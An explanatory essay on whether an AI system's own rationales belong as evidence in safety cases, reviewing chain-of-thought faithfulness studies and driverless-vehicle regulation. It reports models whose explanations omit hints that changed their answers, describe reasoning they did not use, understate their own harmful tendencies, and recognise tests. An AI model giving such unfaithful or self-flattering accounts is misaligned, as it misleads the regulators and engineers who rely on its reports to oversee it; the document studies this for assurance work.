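# Should an AI system's own explanations count as evidence in regulatory safety cases?

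## Safety cases and the reasons an AI system gives

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power, oil and gas, rail and aviation. Regulators read them before letting a system operate. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

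Developers of AI systems now write safety cases too, and some of their systems, unlike reactors, produce text giving reasons for what they do. Driving software can output a planned path with a sentence about why that path is right. A language model can justify a recommendation to a doctor. Such a text is a rationale, whether the system writes it before or after the output. Some developers offer rationales to support safety validation. Whether a regulator should count them as evidence depends on what they are supposed to prove and whether anyone could find out if they were wrong.

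### What a safety case contains

The best-known definition of a safety case for autonomous machines comes from UL 4600, a standard for products that move without human supervision, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020. As quoted by Wagner and Carlan (2024) in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, it defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for one stated application in one stated environment. The application and environment matter because nobody can show that a component is safe in general. Safety is "inherently context-sensitive", as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) put it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

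UL 4600 prescribes the topics a safety case must address. According to UL, the standard does not define pass/fail criteria or set acceptable levels of risk. So the developer has to argue for the worth of each piece of evidence, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument holds.

In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is the test results, analyses or records that the developer relies on. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, require evidence to be "factual". The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

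Take an invented example, a small robot that delivers parcels along pavements.

- **Claim:** in daylight, on the pavements of one named district and at no more than 6 km/h, the robot's risk of injuring a pedestrian is below a limit that the regulator has set.
- **Argument:** the robot injures people by failing to stop in time. If it reliably detects them at more than its stopping distance, injuries will be rare enough.
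- **Evidence from braking tests:** on wet paving the longest delay before braking was 0.3 seconds and the weakest deceleration 1.5 m/s². At 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, which comes to 0.5 + 0.93, or about 1.4 metres.
- **Evidence from detection trials:** in 3,000 staged encounters the robot detected the person at 4 metres or more every time. With no misses in *n* trials, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, here one in a thousand, provided that the staged encounters resemble real ones.

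A regulator may well find one in a thousand too weak for a robot that passes hundreds of people a day, but the regulator can at least dispute a specific number.

Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges to their own argument at every step, and distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. A report that the robot hit a wheelchair user would rebut the claim above, while learning that all 3,000 people in the trials were standing adults would undercut it. Hawkins also separates the risk argument, which includes only items with a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust particular items in the risk argument.

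### Where a rationale could enter

Suppose the robot's software writes a sentence with every manoeuvre, such as "slowing for a pedestrian near the kerb", and the company has kept thousands of these sentences.

The company could list the sentences as a third piece of evidence, directly under the claim that the robot is safe around pedestrians, or it could put them in a confidence argument. The trials show that the robot detected something and stopped. The company might argue that the sentences show it stopped for the right reason, and not because of a painted line where the test crew happened to stand. This second option is more attractive because successful trials alone cannot rule out that the robot was responding to some other cue that was present whenever a pedestrian was.

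Engineers can also use a rationale to challenge a safety case. If one reads "slowing for the painted line", they have a reason to investigate, even if they do not trust the rationale.

Current practice has no obvious place for the first two uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the evidence into seven families: empirical tests, comparisons with a baseline, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operational and field data, and mechanistic analysis of how a model works inside. Logs fall under field data, but a system's own account of its reasons is not one of the families. Mechanistic analysis comes closest, but there an analyst traces the causes by attribution or similar methods instead of relying on the model's explanation.

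Lee and colleagues also found that many safety cases leave the independence of their evidence unstated, which is precisely where a rationale is weak. If the robot's vision system mistakes a painted line for a person, a sentence generated from the same vision system will probably mention a person. The error and the testimony share a source. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a wider point of the same sort about AI agents, whose tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in the case for their own safety. What a rationale needs is corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the system's own account. (Using a language model to draft or review the safety case of some other system, a practice that *LLMs as Judges* (2025) examines, is a different subject, because the model is then not giving evidence about itself.)

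### Rationales and logs

"Explanation" can mean different things, and a safety case can go wrong by treating one kind of explanation as another. Suppose a robot brakes beside a school gate.

If the software wrote "child at the kerb, may step out, slow down" before the robot braked, that text is a chain of thought, a rationale that a model writes before its answer or action. The model continues from this text, so the text can influence what happens next. But the braking may already have been determined, in which case the text had no effect on it.

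An engineer might instead ask the model an hour later why the robot braked and get almost the same words, but they would come from a different process. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes an explanation requested afterwards as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. This computation need not use whatever drove the decision, and it could produce a reasonable story from the answer alone. Experiments with planted hints suggest that this is a practical concern, since the hints change many answers but the explanations seldom mention them.

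Asked about children in general, the same model may reply that it always gives way to them. This statement describes its tendencies and doesn't explain any particular output. Statements of this kind sound the most like safety claims, but they predicted behaviour poorly in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The study had 12 language models forecast their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering things like lying under pressure and giving in to a user's pushback. When the models had only a description of the situation, their forecasts had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to have a general theory of AI assistants but little knowledge of themselves, and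 they gave lower forecasts of harmful behaviour when the question was about them.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using questionnaires. It compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their conduct and found an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was slightly negative for guardedness (roughly, how cautious a model is), the trait for which the human ratings were most reliable.

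Some evidence points the other way. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests some privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar found that training helped on the behaviour in question but also changed it, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before. A developer who retrains a model to report on itself would therefore have to repeat its tests on the retrained model.

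A log differs from the chain of thought, the later explanation and the general statement, which the model produces. It records what went in and what came out, and contains no reasons. It might show that a camera frame arrived at 14:02:07.3, that the detector put a person at 5.2 metres, and that the brakes engaged 0.3 seconds later. The UN regulation on driverless vehicles covers such records separately. A company can store rationales in a log. The log then proves that the model generated a certain sentence at a certain moment, but not that the sentence is true.

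### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either quality without the other.

An intervention test changes the input or the rationale and observes whether the output changes as the rationale implies. In the school gate example, engineers replay the recorded camera images to the robot's software, changing one thing at a time. When they erase the child, the software still brakes. When they put the child back and erase the yellow line painted outside the gate, it does not brake, so the line caused the braking. "I braked for the child" is therefore a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while most readers would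 take the faithful one, "I braked for the yellow line", for a glitch. A reviewer who approves explanations because they sound sensible would miss the hazard that the robot may not brake for a child where there is no yellow line.

A faithful explanation can be evidence that a system is unsafe. An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what caused the behavior. A robot that accurately reports braking because it detected paint has given a faithful explanation, but it may not brake for children.

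Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because human judgement measures only plausibility. Readers who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation misdescribed the model.

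A rationale can therefore be useful without being faithful, and there is evidence that many are useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and automated judges to predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question. Seeing the model's explanation helped both. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker automated judge and 15 for a stronger one, with no clear advantage for chains of thought over explanations requested afterwards. A regulator could reasonably care about that improvement, but the predictions are valuable because someone can check them against the model's real answers.

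An explanation is weak evidence if the system would give it almost as often when it was false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot's software writes "slowing for a pedestrian" in 98 percent of the cases where a pedestrian caused the braking, and in 90 percent of the cases where something else caused it while a pedestrian stood nearby. A reader who starts at even odds between the two should end at 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or a 52 percent chance that the pedestrian was the cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore requires that a test be able to refute an explanation to count as a check on it.

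Faithfulness can still be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness will probably never be found, and they call instead for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This approach suits safety cases rather well, because they already tie every claim to a stated use and environment.

### Three uses, three standards of proof

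How faithful a rationale must be depends on its purpose, which might be to help prove that a system is safe, fulfil a duty to inform somebody, or account for a single decision. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, mapped who needs explanations and when. They studied technical methods, such as scoring how much each input mattered, rather than sentences that a model writes about itself, but their map applies to those too. A regulator approving a system needs explanations of the model and its data as a whole before deployment, and McDermid and colleagues mark explanations of individual predictions as not applicable to system approval. An accident investigator needs explanations after the event, of the particular output as well as the model and its data.

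**Proof of safety** is the most demanding use, because the claim covers everything the system will do in its stated environment, while a rationale covers only one output. Even with thousands of rationales, the developer would have to show how often they are faithful across that environment, including in the rare conditions where accidents happen, and then that the reasons they report are good ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted that there were still no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. Where a developer does manage it, the safety argument will depend mostly on the intervention tests. McDermid and colleagues are more hopeful about explanation in general, and expect it to take a greater role in assurance over time, partly because the testing of machine learning is unlikely to become as rigorous as that of conventional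 software. That is a fair reason to want explanations, but they still have to meet the same standard, and an unverified rationale is a poor way to make up for weak evidence elsewhere.

**A duty to inform** raises the different question of whether the right person received the required information in time and in a form they could use. Plausibility, or at least comprehensibility, matters here because a faithful account that a patient or driver cannot follow would fail them. How faithful the account must be depends on the wording of the duty. A rule that requires a general description of the system's logic may need no rationale at all, but a rule that entitles someone to the reasons for a decision is worth little if the reasons are invented. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that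 the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Meeting the duty does not make the system safe, since a manufacturer can fully inform people about a dangerous product.

**An account of a single decision** has a narrower scope than a proof of safety, but in one respect it must meet a stricter standard. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that AI agents leave behind, distinguishes assurance cases, which concern properties of a system, from the question of whether the evidence about one decision is sufficient. An investigator who wants to know why the robot struck a cyclist does not need a theory of all its behaviour, but does need to know whether its rationale for that decision was faithful. An average cannot establish this. Even if 95 percent of the robot's rationales are faithful, this one may be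 among the other 5 percent, and one would expect to find unfaithful rationales in unusual events such as collisions. Because the event is fixed, the investigator can use the log and the same version of the software to run the moment again with the cyclist removed from the image, and see whether the robot still turns.

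## Language models tested on their stated reasons

Most of the evidence on whether rationales are faithful comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to change one thing in such a question and rerun the model. Researchers have mainly used two tests. In one, they plant a hint in the question and check whether the rationale mentions it. In the other, they show the rationale to an outsider and check whether it helps the outsider predict the model's answers to slightly different questions. Results have been mostly discouraging in the hint tests and fairly encouraging in the prediction tests.

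### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a critical review of this literature, notes that the chains of thought never mentioned the position but contained detailed arguments for whichever answer the model had picked.

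Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the chain of thought and kept the question the same. They shortened the chain, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete half of its reasoning, the answer probably depended little on that reasoning. Answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others. Such results are hard to interpret, though. A model often has several internal routes to an answer, so another route can take over when someone deletes a step that mattered. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be text the model would never have written, in which case the answer may change only because the text is odd.

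The design that later studies copy comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They added a hint pointing to one option and compared the model's answer with the one it gave to the plain question. The hints came in six forms, among them a user's opinion, a visual mark beside one option, and metadata containing the answer. Only the cases in which the hint moved the answer count, because only there do the researchers know one thing that caused it. The score is

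*mention rate = switched answers whose chain mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option*

Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 80 of 500 questions, and the model's chain of thought mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases. The mention rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, and it excludes the other 420 questions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a regulator should not treat length or detail as a sign of candour.

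Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including some that were current in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Mention rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to mention "consistency" hints (35.5 percent), which appeal to an answer the model supposedly gave before, and hints that played on sycophancy (53.9 percent). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code.

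The rates vary widely with the details of the test, so the 89.9 percent figure is not good evidence that the problem is going away. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39 percent of the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 59 percent in one by Chua and Evans. When Cornish and Rogers gave the same model 445 logic puzzles, it mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. The rates also depend on the scoring. Young applied three methods of deciding whether a chain had mentioned the hint to the same 10,276 cases, and the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. For the sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

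Where someone looks for the mention matters even more. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but in only about 28.6 percent of the answers they presented to the user. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may also omit it because the answer is short, and a keyword count is not enough to distinguish the two. Either way, a developer who submits only the user-facing explanations leaves out the more informative text.

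This test yields few scorable cases from the leading commercial models, because when a model ignores the hint, its answer does not switch and the case drops out of the score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's system card, the company wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Resistance to hints is welcome, but the test no longer shows whether a model's rationale names what caused its answer.

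### What a missing hint proves

Barez and colleagues think the failures are systematic. They define an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, and they split this definition into four conditions. For example, a chain of thought might add the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance:** the steps make a difference, so that reversing one of them would change the answer.
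- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the steps. This fails if someone slips the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" into the prompt and the model copies the 32 without mentioning where it came from.
- **Completeness:** the chain leaves out no critical cause, although it need not list every internal operation.
- **Soundness:** the steps are valid.

The last condition fits badly with the others, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. In the 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues required a faithful chain to be procedurally correct, which seems to rule out the robot's true statement that it braked for a yellow line. In the 2026 revision, they say that soundness is not strictly required but still call the four conditions jointly necessary. The looser reading is the useful one for a safety case, because a regulator wants to know about bad reasoning.

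Models can misstate their reasoning even when researchers haven't planted a hint in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which returns a rough result for a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Nobody could have discovered the mismatch by reading the model's explanation alone. Other failures are visible in the text. In one example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change.

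Barez and colleagues consider some of these failures worse than others. They call a chain of thought that rationalises a hinted answer actively misleading, because it describes a process that did not produce the answer. They call one that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false", and consider it useful once someone has validated it.

Their practical worry is that people rely on chains of thought without any such validation. In their hypothetical example, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead, and engineers debug the wrong fault. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 percent, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the computation, and 3.1 percent relied on it specifically for safety or deployment. Among papers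 on autonomous systems, the share was 14 of 37. The 2025 version reported that share as 17 of 27, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but the practice is clearly common.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting the hint from a chain of thought does not show that the chain is unfaithful. A language model computes through many components in parallel, so any short text about that computation has to leave things out. A chain that omits the hint may therefore be an incomplete account of the reasoning rather than a false one.

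Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the finding that models often don't mention hints that influence their answers. They planted hints in three kinds of reasoning question for three small models, and in every setting at least 80 percent of the reasoning chains behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then tested those same chains in other ways. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots, and if the answer changes, the chain had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 percent in the most favourable one. Another test makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

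They also tried repeated sampling. They had the models produce 128 chains for each hinted question and estimated how often a batch of *k* chains would contain at least one that mentions the hint. If *c* of *n* chains mention it, the probability is

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose that 16 of 128 chains mention the hint. A single chain then mentions it 12.5 percent of the time, but a batch of 16 contains at least one mention about 90 percent of the time. Google's Gemma 3 4B did reach nearly 90 percent with batches of 16 when the hint was a professor's opinion. The two Llama models stayed below 50 percent, and when the hint was metadata or a visual mark, larger batches hardly helped any of the three.

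Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as evidence that the chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because more attempts would not help a model whose chains were unfaithful. That is a reasonable reading of the professor hints. But an accident investigator has only the one rationale that the system wrote before the collision, and gains little from learning that one in sixteen alternatives would have named the cause.

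Their last argument is that a chain can transmit the influence of a hint without mentioning the hint. If the prompt says that a professor favours option B, a model may write out considerations in favour of B and then choose B because of them. Those considerations helped to cause the answer, but the reader does not learn why the model came up with them and not the ones for C.

Part of this dispute is about the definition of "faithfulness". Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be complete, so they count one that omits the decisive hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava want to keep completeness separate from faithfulness, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful. In the 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues mention this criticism and answer that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. A regulator mostly does not need to settle the definition, because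 the omitted cause may be the hazard whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful. If a robot brakes partly for the child but mostly for the yellow line, the explanation "child at the kerb" is true but leaves the regulator unaware of the line.

One of Zaman and Srivastava's warnings bears directly on regulation. If mention rates become the target, developers may train models to mention hints without making the rest of their rationales more accurate. Barez and colleagues write that a low mention rate indicates a problem, but they concede that a high one does not guarantee that the other steps in the chain contributed to the answer or that the chain names every important cause.

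### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues base their experiment on a different principle, that a faithful explanation should help anyone who reads it predict the model's answers to similar questions.

1. A language model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same set of real records who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
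3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the first model's answer and the second patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers run the first model on the second patient and check both predictions.

They did this for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets, which also covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas on the road.

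The second case has to be chosen carefully, because the explanation may not bear on it. Mayne and colleagues give an example from an earlier study, in which a model's explanation was that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Taking the second case from real records, close to the first, avoids most such problems.

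Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

Suppose a predictor gets 800 of 1,000 second cases right without the explanations and 860 with them. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. A rise from 50 to 56 percent would give a gain of only 12 percent, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent would give 50 percent, so small changes in accuracy move the measure a lot when the predictor is already nearly perfect. A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

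On average, the explanations of all 18 models helped, with normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent and plain improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalized gain varied by dataset, from 42.8 percent across models on the diabetes records to 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, it was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the shortfall arises because nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for two models by running them repeatedly. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent from the model's explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

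On this principle, an explanation that does not help prediction is suspect, but one that does help could still be unfaithful, as the explanations from Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system are. A sensible-sounding paragraph about heart disease might help just by pointing the predictor to the features that matter.

Mayne and colleagues tested this objection by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written after giving the same answer to the same question. They then measured the gain again, using the three strongest models in each family.

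| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) A model's own explanation was better in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which agrees with *Looking Inward*. The advantage seems real, but it is at least as important that other models' explanations delivered between 88 and 95 percent of the gain (third column). Most of what the predictors learned could therefore have come from another competent model, and only the small remainder had to come from the system itself.

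Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading (in an earlier version, egregiously unfaithful) when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate listed. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

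The wider pattern, unlike that example, does not suggest that models are covering up a bias. On the income data, changes of race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changes of education or occupation did. On the breast cancer data, the main source of risk was a change in whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which raised the risk by a factor of 1.83. Mayne and colleagues think that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use task-relevant features. This is less sinister than concealment, but it is awkward for anyone hoping to use the rationales in a safety argument, because those are the features that matter there.

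*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar prediction test to open-ended explanations of model behaviour, with less favourable results. Explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not help any of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. The study suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because it is easier to say what mattered in a table of ten features than in a long conversation. A developer who wants to cite a gain from explanations in a safety case would therefore have to measure it on the system's own task, in the environment that the safety case names.

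*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the new answer themselves. Researchers try to prevent this with instructions. The prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses the same gain measure, tells the predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour and not to solve the question. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations also protects against the simplest form of this error, since a predictor that ignored every explanation would show no gain. A low gain could still come from a predictor that made little use of the explanations, and not from poor explanations.

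### Two tests, two properties

A rationale can pass the prediction test and fail the hint test, or the reverse. Suppose that some patient records contain a note with a junior doctor's guess. A model reads one of these records, answers that the patient does not have heart disease, and explains that the patient is young. The model does give weight to age, so someone who reads the explanation will tend to predict the model's answer for an older patient correctly. But the model also follows the doctor's guess wherever there is one, and never mentions it. A hint test would expose this, while the prediction test would miss it unless the second patient's record had a different note. If the model instead wrote "I followed the note", the explanation would pass the hint test but be nearly useless for predicting the model's answer for a patient whose record has no note.

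The hint test checks whether the rationale discloses one particular cause, which the researchers chose because they could control it. The prediction test measures how much the rationale reveals, on average, about the model's behaviour in nearby cases. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, evaluate the two separately, even though they train models with a single method. Lanham and colleagues' edits measure a third property, whether the written text had any causal effect on the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues do not measure this because they expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

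*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* disagree less than their titles suggest, and Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind co-wrote both. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and they allow that the written steps may be a necessary part of the computation on hard problems. They reject treating a chain as sufficient without further verification. Mayne and colleagues describe their measure as an average that may not provide enough assurance where safety requires worst-case guarantees. A gain of 30 percent is a fair reason to think that a system's rationales carry information, but not to trust any particular one.

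All of these figures apply to ordinary use only if the model writes its rationales there as it does in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often recognise tests. When they do, a mention rate or a gain describes rationales under test conditions, and the developer needs separate grounds for applying it to the system in service. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs of such recognition in their own experiment and warn that it could distort future ones. Repeating the measurements on cases from real operation would help, provided that the records contain enough information to rerun the decisions.

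## Approving driverless vehicles: the UN regulation and recorded data

Under new international rules, the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle will have to submit a safety case and fit a data recorder. The regulator will then have a human-written argument that the vehicle is safe and a partial record of what it did on the road. Explanations written by the vehicle's own software have no obvious place in this scheme.

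The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted on 24 June 2026 to approve the rules in two instruments. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. A type approval is an authority's certificate, issued before sale, that a vehicle design meets the rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

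The Regulation can enter into force only after members of the 1958 agreement have had six months to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026, so they have until 30 January 2027. If more than one-fifth object, the Regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force at once, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about a month after the vote, which is inconsistent with the notification. The Global Technical Regulation has no such objection period, but it takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

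### What a manufacturer has to show

An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no single performance figure determines whether a system meets this overall standard. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) show that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the Forum in March that the drafts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale.

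Even the comparison with a human driver is open to argument. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer would explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and no one method would be presumed better than another.

The EU already has a rule of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out in detail who checks what. The approval authority first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding hazards, making someone responsible for them and correcting them over the life of the vehicle. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, and must withdraw it if it discovers major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately. The manufacturer must also show that it runs independent internal audits, for instance every two years. A manufacturer can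 meet all these requirements and still build a dangerous vehicle, so the authority also needs evidence about the vehicle.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that evidence goes into the safety case, which a type-approval authority reviews under the UN Regulation. In the EU rule, the authority or a testing body acting for it makes "targeted spot checks and tests". The spot checks must establish, among other things, that the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical". A fluent rationale could make a weak argument look better on that criterion. The authority must also assess whether the validation plans are robust enough to demonstrate safety and whether the manufacturer has completed them properly.

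The authority then tests the vehicle. It picks the combinations of speed, obstacle and road curvature, and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist at 15 km/h. It also simulates internal failures by applying false output signals to individual units, and compares the vehicle's reaction with the manufacturer's hazard analysis. This is much like an intervention test, except that the account being checked comes from the manufacturer, not from the system itself.

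Physical tests cannot provide all the evidence for a safety case. The EU rule gives manufacturers an indicative target of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/*n* rule used for the delivery robot's detection trials, showing this would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. Manufacturers therefore have to use simulations, staged scenarios and analysis to argue that a vehicle will be safe in situations no vehicle has yet met. Rationales would understandably appeal to them, because a driving system can produce millions, and each one seems to show why the system would behave well in the next situation as well as in this one.

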